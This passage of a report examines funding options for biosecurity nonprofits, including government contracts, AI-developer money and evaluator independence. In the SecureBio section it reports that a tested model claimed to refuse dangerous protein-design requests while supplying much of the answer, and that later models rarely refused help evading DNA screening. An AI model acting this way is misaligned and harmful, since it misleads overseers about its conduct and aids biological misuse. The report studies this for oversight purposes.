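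| | Grant | Cooperative agreement | Contract | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the work | Mostly the recipient | Recipient and agency together | The agency | Negotiable |
| When money arrives | As the recipient needs it, or after a claim | Same as a grant | Usually after an invoice | Often at agreed milestones |
| Overhead | A negotiated rate, or up to 15% | Same as a grant | Actual costs, or part of a fixed price | Negotiable |
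| Who controls publication | Usually the recipient | Usually the recipient, sometimes after agency review | Often the agency | Negotiable |
| How the agency can end it early | If it no longer serves the agency's goals or priorities | Same as a grant | For the government's convenience | As the agreement provides |

Even when a federal grant pays in advance, the recipient is supposed to draw only what it will spend almost immediately. The recipient therefore doesn't have a cash reserve, as it would if a private donor paid for a whole year upfront.

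Grants may also leave part of a group's overhead uncovered. Suppose a group spends $1.6 million a year directly on projects and $400,000 on rent, accounting and management, so its overhead is 25% of its direct costs. If it has no negotiated rate and charges the standard 15%, the grant covers $240,000 of the overhead, and the group has to find the other $160,000 elsewhere. A contract that reimburses actual costs can cover all the overhead, but only if the group's accounting system can document the costs to the government's satisfaction.

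Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract for work it no longer wants, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier can recover the cost of completed work and reasonable closing costs, but not the income it expected from the rest of the contract.

US grants may soon offer little more protection than contracts. An agency can already end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The White House budget office (OMB) and 41 agencies have proposed letting agencies end a grant whenever they decide that doing so is in their interest. The law firm analysis *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* points out that OMB deliberately copied this idea from contracts. The proposed rule would also let agencies suspend a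 grant for up to 90 days.

Under the same proposal, political appointees would check that each discretionary award advances the president's priorities. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that an appointee could use this check to punish an applicant for unrelated views. A president's supporters could reply that an elected government should decide what its discretionary grants are for. Recipients may like some features of the proposal, including more multi-year awards, according to *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026).

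Congress has blocked the proposed OMB grants rule until December 11, 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) urges scientists to lobby for an extension, but none of the pending funding bills contains one, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

Other transactions avoid many of the standard rules. GAO (2025), Congress's auditor, found that this flexibility may attract suppliers that don't usually work with the Defense Department but can weaken oversight of costs. A small nonprofit could in principle negotiate better terms on publication or payment, but it would need a good lawyer, and the agency would usually have much more bargaining power.

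### What late payment costs a small group

Suppose a group of ten people spends $2 million a year, or about $167,000 a month. A donor has always covered the full year's costs each January. The donor leaves, and the group wins a government contract that reimburses the same $2 million.

If an agency reimburses each dollar 60 days after the group spends it, the group always has about $333,000 outstanding, or $500,000 if reimbursement takes 90 days. But agencies often count the delay from the invoice, and a group that bills monthly can't invoice for January until the end of the month. By the time the first payment arrives, the group has spent $500,000 if payment takes 60 days from the invoice, or $667,000 if it takes 90.

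The group needs that much working capital (cash to cover its costs until the government pays) for as long as the contract lasts, because new costs replace the ones just reimbursed. A group with $600,000 in reserve appears to have more than three months of runway, but it would run out of cash before its first payment if the agency paid 90 days after the invoice.

Borrowing $667,000 at 10% would cost about $67,000 a year, and federal rules generally don't let recipients charge that interest to the award. If a political dispute stopped payments for 43 days, the length of the US government shutdown in late 2025, the group would need another $236,000. A stopgap budget is much less disruptive because payments on existing awards continue, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains.

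A departing donor could help a lot by providing working capital for government contracts. A wind-down grant of $667,000 would fund the whole group for only four months. As working capital, the same money could support $2 million of government work every year, and the group would still have it when the contracts ended. This only makes sense if the group has a good chance of winning the contracts.

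### What the United States buys

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most obvious US customer for biological tests of AI models. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists five suppliers: SecureBio, the large research nonprofit Battelle, the consultancy Deloitte, Frontier Design Group and Signature Science. The agreements have a $3 million ceiling and an initial term of one year, with options for four more years.

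The $3 million ceiling is a poor guide to income because these are "basic ordering agreements", which set terms for future orders without obliging the government to place any. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* records one order placed with SecureBio, worth $331,800 and effective from October 2025. That is 11% of the ceiling and about a quarter of SecureBio's average annual income from its general support grant.

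The State Department has offered larger sums. In June 2026 it invited proposals for safeguards against the misuse of AI models that work with chemical and biological molecules. *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026) lists a total of $4 million for about three cooperative agreements, an average of about $1.3 million each. Nonprofits could apply, but the lead organization had to be based in the United States. Applicants had 22 days, which favored organizations that already had partners and staff who could write a federal proposal.

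Defense and intelligence agencies pay for more technical work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research with possible military uses. In 2017 its Safe Genes program gave $65 million to seven teams working on ways to control gene editing, including one led by Kevin Esvelt, who later co-founded SecureBio. DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), paid contractors including Battelle and Signature Science to develop software that recognizes dangerous DNA sequences. Those two contractors later won places on the CAISI list, so early government work seems to help a supplier win more of it.

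The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, paid the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance tens of millions of dollars for research on diseases abroad. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services suspended EcoHealth from funding by any federal agency, mainly over its handling of an NIH grant for research in Wuhan, and in January 2025 the department barred it for five years. Because one department's decision can cut off funding from every federal agency, having three of them as funders may be no safer than having one.

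BARDA is less likely to fund policy groups. Its antiviral prize went to institutions with laboratories, and a group that writes screening policy would have nothing to submit.

The Department of Homeland Security plans to pay the Battelle National Biodefense Institute $480 million over ten years to keep running a federal biodefense laboratory in Maryland, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS announces intent to re-award $480M National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*. This is the largest contract for a biosecurity nonprofit, and at $48 million a year it equals nearly three quarters of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2025. But it isn't comparable to other nonprofits' contracts, because Battelle set up the institute to run this laboratory and the department plans to award the contract without competition.

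### What Britain and the European Union buy

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has bought much of its outside biology and chemistry work from Deloitte. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from the British science and technology department, records a £400,000 contract for automated tests. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records another for £950,000 and lists price as the award criterion. Deloitte expected to subcontract only 9% of the second contract, for laboratory studies. The institute said it would give detailed guidance for every deliverable, so Deloitte had little freedom to choose the questions.

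Universities and nonprofits have won smaller contracts. Imperial College's consulting company received £210,281 to run a randomized trial of whether AI helps non-experts with laboratory biology, according to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies*. RAND Europe, a nonprofit research institute, won £348,959 for six months of work on AI risks to critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from AI risks, not specifically biological ones.

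The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is Britain's rough equivalent of DARPA. Parliament exempted it from ordinary procurement rules so that it could back unusual projects quickly. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program concerns mathematical guarantees about AI systems. A biosecurity group would have to fit its work to a topic chosen by one of the agency's program directors.

Specialist nonprofits had more success with the European Commission. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law on the most capable models, chose a consortium led by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) describes the work as its second major government contract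 for biological evaluations. SecureBio will supply existing tests, build new ones and compare AI models with human experts.

According to *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), the tender offered €1.8 million for this work. If the consortium received the full amount, it has €600,000 a year for three years. That averages €100,000 a year for each of the six organizations, which might pay for one specialist at each.

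SamuelK, who works for a company that helps firms bid for EU tenders, wrote that standard consultancies usually win because they know the paperwork. He has a commercial interest, but Deloitte's British contracts are consistent with his claim. He advised organizations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner. This gives a small group access to larger contracts, but as a subcontractor it may not be paid until the lead organization is.

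The EU's Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) works on detecting outbreaks and securing medical supplies. BidSonar, a tender database, describes a service that searches literature and databases for health threats on HERA's behalf, and lists the Institute for Scientific Exchange, an Italian research foundation, as the previous winner of such work. HaDEA, the EU agency that handles many health contracts, has also bought pathogen measurement for early warning, under framework agreements worth up to €18.8 million (HaDEA (2025)). As with CAISI's agreements, the agency is not committed to spending the maximum.

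### Secrecy and foreign staff

Some government work requires access to classified information. A US organization can get a facility clearance only if an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a particular need. Its employees generally have to be US citizens to get a clearance themselves. In Britain, the usual clearance for secret material normally requires about five years of residence. A small group may wait months before its staff can begin the work.

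Unclassified work can also exclude foreign staff. Under US export rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague in Boston can count as exporting it to that person's country. Research that the group is free to publish is generally exempt, but a contract that gives the agency control over publication can remove the exemption. Suppose three members of the ten-person group are foreign nationals who can't work on the contract. The group must find other money to pay them and keep the restricted files from them, even though they previously worked on every project.

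Publication limits matter even when every employee qualifies. In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Keeping them private makes sense because developers could train their models to pass a public test and attackers might learn from the questions. But other researchers then can't check whether the test measures anything useful, and the group may have less published work to show its next funder.

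### What governments rarely buy

Organizations generally can't use US federal awards to lobby. They can lobby with other money, within the limits of tax law, but they must account for it separately. A campaign to extend DNA screening rules to private laboratories will therefore need private donors, even if the group running it gets most of its income from government contracts.

Governments also have little reason to pay for criticism of themselves. An agency may hire a group to look for weaknesses in an AI company's safeguards, but officials are less likely to commission a public report showing that their own screening policy doesn't work. The group may decide not to write such a report even if no rule forbids it, because the same officials will award next year's contract.

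Early ideas are hard to fund through government contracts because an agency usually has to describe what it wants before anyone can bid. Few officials could have written a tender for work on the risks of mirror bacteria before scientists had persuaded them that the danger was real. DARPA and ARIA accept more uncertainty, but their staff still have to choose the subject.

Government funding is even harder to use for work between rival states. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese scientists can be useful because the participants don't represent their governments. If one government pays, the other side may reasonably doubt the participants' independence. MacArthur funded such talks on nuclear issues, and a defense contract would have been a poor replacement.

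### Do government grants drive out private money?

A government grant can reduce a charity's private income, an effect economists call crowding out. Donors may give less because they feel they have already paid through their taxes, and the charity may put less effort into fundraising. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) separated these two effects using data on more than 8,000 charities and found that private income fell by about 75% of the value of a government grant.

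In the working paper, Andreoni and Payne attribute between 70% and all of the fall in private income to reduced fundraising, depending on which organizations they include. A $1,000 grant reduced fundraising expenses by $141. On these figures, a charity that wins a $1 million grant loses $750,000 in private income but saves $141,000 on fundraising, so it has $391,000 more to spend on its work.

Later studies were more encouraging. Andreoni's NBER summary, *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, reports that in Canada, people who gave directly gave more after a government grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality. The loss came from fundraising events. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith also compared British charities that won lottery grants with those that applied and were turned down. They found no crowding out overall, and small charities benefited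 most. This comparison is probably more convincing, because all the charities had wanted a grant and prepared an application.

None of these studies is about organizations with two or three foundation donors. The director of a small biosecurity group may do all the fundraising and also write the government proposals. A large contract would leave the director less time to meet new donors, and if the government canceled it, the group would have neither the contract nor new donors. The contract might also lead the group's main foundation to reduce its grant, though the field loses less if the foundation gives the savings to another biosecurity group.

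Andreoni and Payne suggested that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. This would keep charities fundraising, but it would be risky for a group that had just lost its main donor. More simply, the board could keep fundraising in the director's duties and the budget after a contract arrives.

### Is public money the only durable base?

The case for relying on government is that taxes, unlike donations, can make everyone contribute to protection that benefits everyone. Governments can also afford things that private donors can't easily sustain. For example, the mask stockpile that Snyder-Beattie proposes could cost about three times what Coefficient Giving gave to all biosecurity work from January to early September 2026.

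This shows that governments should pay, but not that they will keep paying. MacArthur supported nuclear security for almost four decades, while the government closed USAID in less than six months. A foundation's board can change its mind too, but it doesn't face an election or need a new budget from Congress every year.

A government can also keep paying for a task but change suppliers. If Britain bought biological tests of AI models for the next 20 years and gave every contract to Deloitte, the public would still have a lasting testing program, but a nonprofit that had built its staff around those tests could close. The Maryland laboratory is less likely to close because the government owns the building and needs somebody to run it. Even so, the Trump administration proposed closing it in 2017, and Congress kept it open.

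Legislators can make public money more reliable by committing it for longer. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield to buy vaccines and treatments for biological and other attacks. The aim was to assure companies that they would have a buyer if they succeeded in developing these products. But Congress later moved some of the money to other purposes.

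## Money from AI developers and the foundations tied to them

AI developers can pay for biosecurity without waiting for Congress. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund each hold company shares worth tens of billions of dollars, more than enough to replace Good Ventures' funding in this field. But some of the organizations that could use the money also test the developers' AI models, and their tests are useful only if outsiders can trust them.

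### What developers pay for

| Channel | Who decides | What the money buys | Can it pay general costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fee | The developer | Tests of a particular model | Only from the overhead or surplus in the price |
| Company grant | The developer | Usually a named project | Seldom |
| AI Safety Fund | The developers' industry association | Narrow research projects | Seldom |
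| Free model access | The developer | Use of its models | No |
| Investment in a startup | The developer | Shares in the startup | Nonprofits can't receive it |
| Grant from a body that holds company shares | Its board or managers | Whatever they choose | Yes, if they allow it |

Evaluators set their fees differently. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing their models and does other tests for free. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, generally asks for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). If an evaluation costs $200,000, a fee that only covers the cost adds nothing to the evaluator's reserves, while a fee of $250,000 leaves $50,000 that the evaluator can spend on anything, including work that no developer would buy.

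Company grants tend to be small, and much of their stated value is not cash. OpenAI chose 14 organizations from more than 400 applicants to share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. One was NTI, which is studying how to share information about biological risks from AI across borders. Each organization could also get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, so the credits could total as much as 14 times the cash. But credits help a group's budget only by replacing purchases it would have made. If NTI would have spent $50,000 on AI models anyway, $1 million in credits would free $50,000 for salaries.

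OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's AI biosecurity laboratory credits and access, worth up to £100 million from each company according to Stan, but the laboratory will still need cash to pay its biologists.

Access to a developer's models can also come with conditions. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers vetted developers and US government partners a model built for biological research. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists nonprofits among the organizations that could qualify for such access, which OpenAI can narrow or revoke "as circumstances change". An organization that builds its outbreak analysis around one company's model could therefore lose an essential tool even if its funding continues.

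OpenAI has also invested in biodefense startups, including Valthos and Red Queen Bio. These investments add to the world's defenses against biological threats but do little for the organizations that depend on Good Ventures, because nonprofits can't sell shares to investors.

The AI Safety Fund was an attempt to put some distance between developers and the researchers they pay. It began in late 2023 and had just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors, including Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 applicants, who received more than $5 million in total. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

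The Meridian Institute, the fund's first manager, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by the same four companies, took over the fund, which made it less independent of the developers. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" research, so the fund is also less useful for paying an organization's general costs.

### The OpenAI Foundation

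The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the company's success. The two also have almost identical boards.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) called this a dramatic increase in its giving. The $1 billion covers medical research, the effects of AI on jobs, community programs and "AI resilience", the foundation's term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* explains that this spending includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. That commitment has no public deadline.

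The foundation's biosecurity priorities are close to Coefficient Giving's. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba favors defenses that work against any pathogen, including early detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Organizations that lost Good Ventures' support could probably apply without changing their work much. The foundation would need about 15% of its first-year budget to match the $150 million in biosecurity grants that Coefficient Giving had made in 2026 by early September.

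The foundation has not yet committed nearly that much. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the AI resilience program, wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. That money has to cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. An equal split would give biosecurity about $33 million. The foundation has so far put more into medical research, with $100 million in a first set of grants and more than $125 million for public health datasets, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes.

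The OpenAI Foundation can give general support. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations, an average of about $195,000 each. For a biosecurity policy group with six employees, an unrestricted grant of that size could be more useful than a larger one for a single project.

Taylor also says the foundation will support independent tests of AI models. This creates a conflict of interest even if nobody at OpenAI interferes. An evaluator that found a serious fault in an OpenAI model could reduce the value of the shares that pay for its grant.

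### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and contributed 846.8 million shares to it, or 5% of the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued those shares at about $74 billion as of November 23. At that value, spending 0.1% of the fund each year would provide $74 million, more than Coefficient Giving's total biosecurity grants in 2025. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises 50% above a baseline.

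Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start paying out. The company has said only that it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

It is also unclear how much biosecurity will receive, if anything. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and gives AI's effects on workers as an example. Biosecurity would fit such a broad purpose. But Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so a campaign for DNA screening laws would need another donor.

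ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as an entity within the company. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this structure over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. But the structure gives weaker protection to the money's purpose, because a US charity has to keep its assets in charitable use and report its grants publicly each year, while a company's subsidiary generally doesn't.

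Anthropic's founders will therefore have a lot of influence over the fund. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. An organization that disagrees with them about AI safety can't assume that a separate charitable board will judge its application.

### The $17.2 million grant to SecureBio

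In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced a $17.2 million grant to SecureBio's Detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's other division, its AI team, tests models from OpenAI and other developers.

The discussions began at the company in May 2025, when Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection work, met Yo Shavit, who was then working on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman told his colleagues, they mainly responded that OpenAI could start by not making models that help people cause pandemics. Shavit and Zaremba later moved from the company to the foundation and continued the discussions there.

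SecureBio plans to use the grant to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found eleven days earlier would have about a thirteenth as many infections. It also plans to extend its nasal swab program to three more cities and sequence much more material each week. It aims to do all this within a year.

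The grant is about 13 times the yearly general support that Open Philanthropy described in 2024. A grant this large could leave SecureBio with costs that no other donor will cover, but some of the spending is easy to reverse. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because sequencing supplies were expensive. If the money stopped, SecureBio could cut back on samples before laying anyone off.

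SecureBio has several safeguards against pressure from OpenAI. Its detection and AI teams have separate leaders and budgets. The grant can pay only for detection, and it does not limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish or say. SecureBio also refuses funding that depends on the results of an evaluation. Developers see its public reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavorable findings.

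Even with separate budgets, the two teams' interests remain partly linked. Suppose SecureBio has $2 million in general support and spends half on each team. If the foundation then pays for all the detection work, SecureBio can move the detection team's $1 million to the AI team. The AI team would then suffer if the foundation left, even though it received none of the foundation's money.

The safeguards faced a test in April 2026, when the AI team evaluated an unreleased version of GPT-5.5. The team's leaders knew that the foundation had been encouraging for months but had not yet decided on the grant. SecureBio found that the model sometimes refused a dangerous request and then gave much of the answer anyway, as part of a supposedly safer alternative. When asked to plan a protein design project, the model said in every run that it was refusing, but many of its answers still met criteria for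 the original task. OpenAI had switched off its separate biological filters for these tests, so ordinary users might not have seen the same answers.

SecureBio published these findings while the decision was pending, which Kaufman considers the best evidence of the team's independence. It is good evidence that the team was willing to publish bad news, but weaker evidence that money had no effect on the report's tone. The opening summary describes "relatively robust refusals" without mentioning that refusals sometimes contained the answer, which Kaufman regarded as the most serious finding. There may be an innocent explanation, since the model did withhold practical details in many conversations. But if funding did influence an honest evaluator, it would probably affect choices of emphasis like this one.

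SecureBio's later reports were also critical. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. After the grant, SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra very rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. None of this suggests that OpenAI was buying silence, though nobody can know what SecureBio would have written without the grant.

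Kaufman can still imagine the AI team going easier on OpenAI to help Detection win its next grant, because the company and the foundation have nearly the same directors. He worries less about explicit pressure than about the team gradually becoming more generous, and he has asked readers to point out anything that looks unfair in either direction. He promised to speak publicly, and resign if necessary, if anyone used Detection's funding to influence the evaluations. His division receives the money, which gives him a reason to defend the grant, so his willingness to describe its risks is more reassuring.

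### Should those who create a risk pay to reduce it?

Developers profit from models that may increase biological risk, while most of the people at risk have no say in what the developers release. It seems fair for developers to pay for some of the defenses, just as a factory should pay to clean up the river it pollutes.

It is uncertain whether AI models raise biological risk, because they have so far been much better at passing tests of biological knowledge than at helping novices in laboratories. But a developer can owe something for creating a risk even if no disaster follows, just as a company that stores explosives near a town should pay for precautions before it knows whether the explosives will ever go off.

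The step from "developers should pay" to "nonprofits should accept their grants" is weaker. A pollution tax gives a factory a reason to pollute less because the bill grows with the damage, and the factory doesn't choose who gets the money. With a voluntary grant, OpenAI's grantmakers can choose both the amount and the recipient, and neither has to depend on how dangerous its models are.

A grant from the OpenAI Foundation is even less like a tax, because it doesn't make the company pay for the risk. The foundation already holds its shares for public benefit, so a grant to SecureBio does not reduce the company's profits or the wealth of its other shareholders. If the foundation had spent the $17.2 million on Alzheimer's disease instead, OpenAI would have paid the same amount. The grant may still be an excellent use of charitable money.

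The fairness argument therefore supports a compulsory charge much better than it supports voluntary gifts. Until such a charge exists, refusing the gifts would slow outbreak detection without making developers pay more.

### Does payment soften criticism?

Payment can soften an evaluator's criticism only if the evaluator wants more money, the payer dislikes bad results, and the evaluator has some freedom in how it presents them. The first and third conditions are nearly always met. As the GPT-5.5 report shows, even an evaluator whose scores are completely accurate has to decide which findings to put in the summary.

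Payment from a developer is more likely to distort what an evaluator publishes than what it tells the developer in private. Developers have good reasons to learn about a fault before release, when fixing it is cheaper and less embarrassing. OpenAI, for example, fixed the screening problem that SecureBio found in Astra. But a developer may be much less happy to see a public report describe a fault it hasn't fixed.

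Even a small effect on future funding could matter to an evaluator's managers, without anyone making a threat. If a harsh report lowered the chance of another $17.2 million grant by two percentage points, the expected loss would be $344,000, slightly more than SecureBio's first order from the US government for biological evaluations.

Kaufman points out that evaluation fees create a closer tie than the grant. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, with no separation between the team that received the money and the team that judged the model. But a fee is usually much smaller than $17.2 million, and an evaluator paid by several developers depends less on any one of them.

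Other evaluators set different limits. Apollo Research accepts fees from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, but not grants or investments. This keeps the payment in proportion to the work. A similar policy would probably have ruled out a grant directly from OpenAI, and might also rule out one from the OpenAI Foundation, depending on whether the two count as the same organization. Apollo Research also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, so either its rule does not cover pooled money or the rule came later.

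METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can work on their own, is stricter about such funding. Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it had never accepted payment from leading AI developers for evaluations. It also rules out donations from those companies' employees, according to its fundraising page, *METR*. By August 2026 it had still raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is more than four times the SecureBio grant.

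METR has succeeded while refusing developers' money, but most biosecurity groups are much less well known. If Good Ventures left, a strict policy against taking such money would also rule out some of the richest remaining donors when an organization most needed them.

Refusing money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR uses free model access from the companies it assesses, and only the developer can let an outsider test a model before release. A company that disliked a report could invite someone else next time. No conflict-of-interest policy can remove this source of influence, but a law requiring developers to give qualified evaluators access would.

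### Could better defenses make developers less careful?

Developers might relax their safeguards if they believed that detection and protective equipment had made a biological attack less dangerous, but they would have to relax them quite a lot to cancel the benefit of the new defenses.

If faster detection reduces the expected harm from an attack by 20%, the chance of an attack would have to rise by 25% to cancel the benefit, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If a third of the risk comes from one developer's models, the risk from those models would have to rise by 75% to cancel it, if the other risks stayed the same. Detection also helps against natural outbreaks, which the developer's safeguards don't prevent.

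Kaufman thinks developers' reputations, legal liability and sense of responsibility affect their safeguards much more than a detection grant does. SecureBio's system would also cover only one of several ways to cause large-scale biological harm, so a developer should not treat it as a substitute for its own safeguards. A company under commercial pressure might do so anyway, particularly if a safeguard is annoying its paying customers.

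He is more worried that the grant could give OpenAI political cover. OpenAI could cite it as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem, even though the foundation made the grant, and the public or lawmakers might then demand less. This effect is harder to estimate than a developer's own reaction, because a weaker law would apply to every developer. If the grant helped defeat a useful safety law, the damage could easily exceed the benefit of faster detection.

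But refusing one grant would do little to prevent this, because OpenAI can also point to its £100 million in credits for the British laboratory, its biodefense plan and its startup investments. A recipient can do more by staying willing to criticize the donor in public. Kaufman accepted the money but has still urged people to keep pressing OpenAI and other developers to slow down, and to support regulation. This is easier for him than it would be for the head of a small policy group with no other large donor.

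### Ways to loosen the tie

A levy on AI developers would answer the fairness argument most directly. The government would charge developers according to their revenue or the risk of their models, and an independent body would distribute the money. For example, a charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of combined revenue would raise $100 million a year. Developers could not punish a critic by withholding payment, although they could lobby against the levy. The levy would depend on legislators, who might redirect the proceeds, as Congress did with part of Project BioShield's funding.

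In a blind pool, developers would pay in advance, and independent managers would choose an evaluator for each model without telling it how much each developer had contributed. An evaluator could then criticize Google's model without fear of losing Google's share of the money. Setting up such a pool would not need a new law. The AI Safety Fund is only a partial example, because its donors are publicly known and their own association manages it. Even in an independent pool, the donors might all prefer weak regulation, so the pool would work better for paying for tests than for funding policy groups.

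A large gift paid all at once would give a single organization the most freedom, because neither the OpenAI Foundation nor OpenAI could then use future payments as leverage. To provide SecureBio with $17.2 million a year indefinitely at a 5% payout, the foundation would have to give it $344 million, about 1.4% of the foundation's $25 billion commitment. A gift meant to be fully spent over five years at the same annual rate would cost $86 million, not counting investment returns.

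Endowing the program before it has shown that it can produce results in three days would be risky, because the foundation could not stop paying if the detection system didn't work. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year grant now, followed by a five-year grant if an outside panel confirmed that SecureBio had met its targets. People who don't oversee OpenAI would decide on the longer grant, and the staff would get more than a year of security.

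Evaluators can also reduce the influence of money without changing their donors. To protect the scores from bias, they could have biologists grade written answers without knowing which company's model produced them. They could also have someone outside the organization write the summary from the full results, since evaluators are probably more likely to slant the emphasis unknowingly than the scores.

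### How this money could stop

The OpenAI Foundation is new and was still looking for an executive director when Taylor described its plans. Whoever runs it in 2028 may prefer medical research, which is more popular and easier to explain than preventing rare disasters. The foundation could meet its $25 billion commitment while giving very little to biosecurity, because the commitment also covers curing diseases. Only organizations with multi-year grants would have grounds to complain.

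If OpenAI or Anthropic did badly, its own budget would shrink, and so would the value of its shares held for charity. This does not seem imminent at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reports had $131 billion on hand in October, although its growth had slowed in the third quarter. If a developer went bankrupt, evaluators that had earned fees would be in a better position than those that had received gifts, because they could show a court that they had given work in return. Credits could become worthless immediately if the company stopped running its models.

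A dispute could end the money much faster. If criticized, the developer could stop ordering evaluations, withdraw access to its models or decline to renew a grant without admitting why. Outsiders would find it hard to tell punishment from an ordinary change of priorities.

SecureBio's detection grant is somewhat easier to judge because its goals are public and measurable. If SecureBio gets results in three days, reaches its sequencing target and adds the three cities, but the foundation still declines to continue funding it, people will know to ask why. A policy group with a grant to "improve preparedness" would find it much harder to show that it had done what it was funded to do.

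## Employees and founders with AI company shares

Anthropic's seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares, twice as many as the company's Public Benefit Fund holds, and have promised to give 80% of them away. About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part in its share donation program. If one of these donors turns down a biosecurity group, the group can ask another, which it can't do with a single foundation. But most of the owners can't sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and they have said little publicly about what they will fund.

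### From a share to a grant

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in 2022 and received 40,000 shares that vest over several years. The engineer has to stay at the company until they have all vested to keep them all. If Anthropic granted options instead, the engineer must first buy the shares at a set price. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, urges staff to find out whether they hold shares or options, because the taxes and dates can differ a lot.

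Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, adding three for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones, as Canelakes reports from the company's stock market filing. Employees hired before 2025 could reportedly pledge up to half their shares at the three-to-one rate, while those hired later can pledge up to a quarter. The added shares have no vote. They otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary shares and generally become ordinary shares when an outsider buys them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A charity should therefore get the full market price for them.

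The engineer can put the shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives donors an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, names Daffy as one provider that works with Anthropic. The engineer can't take the shares back, but US law sets no deadline for giving the money to charities. American donor-advised funds held more than $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and over a third of accounts make no grants in a typical year. Daffy's chief executive expects AI workers to give faster than earlier donors did, and he may be right, but his company sells these accounts.

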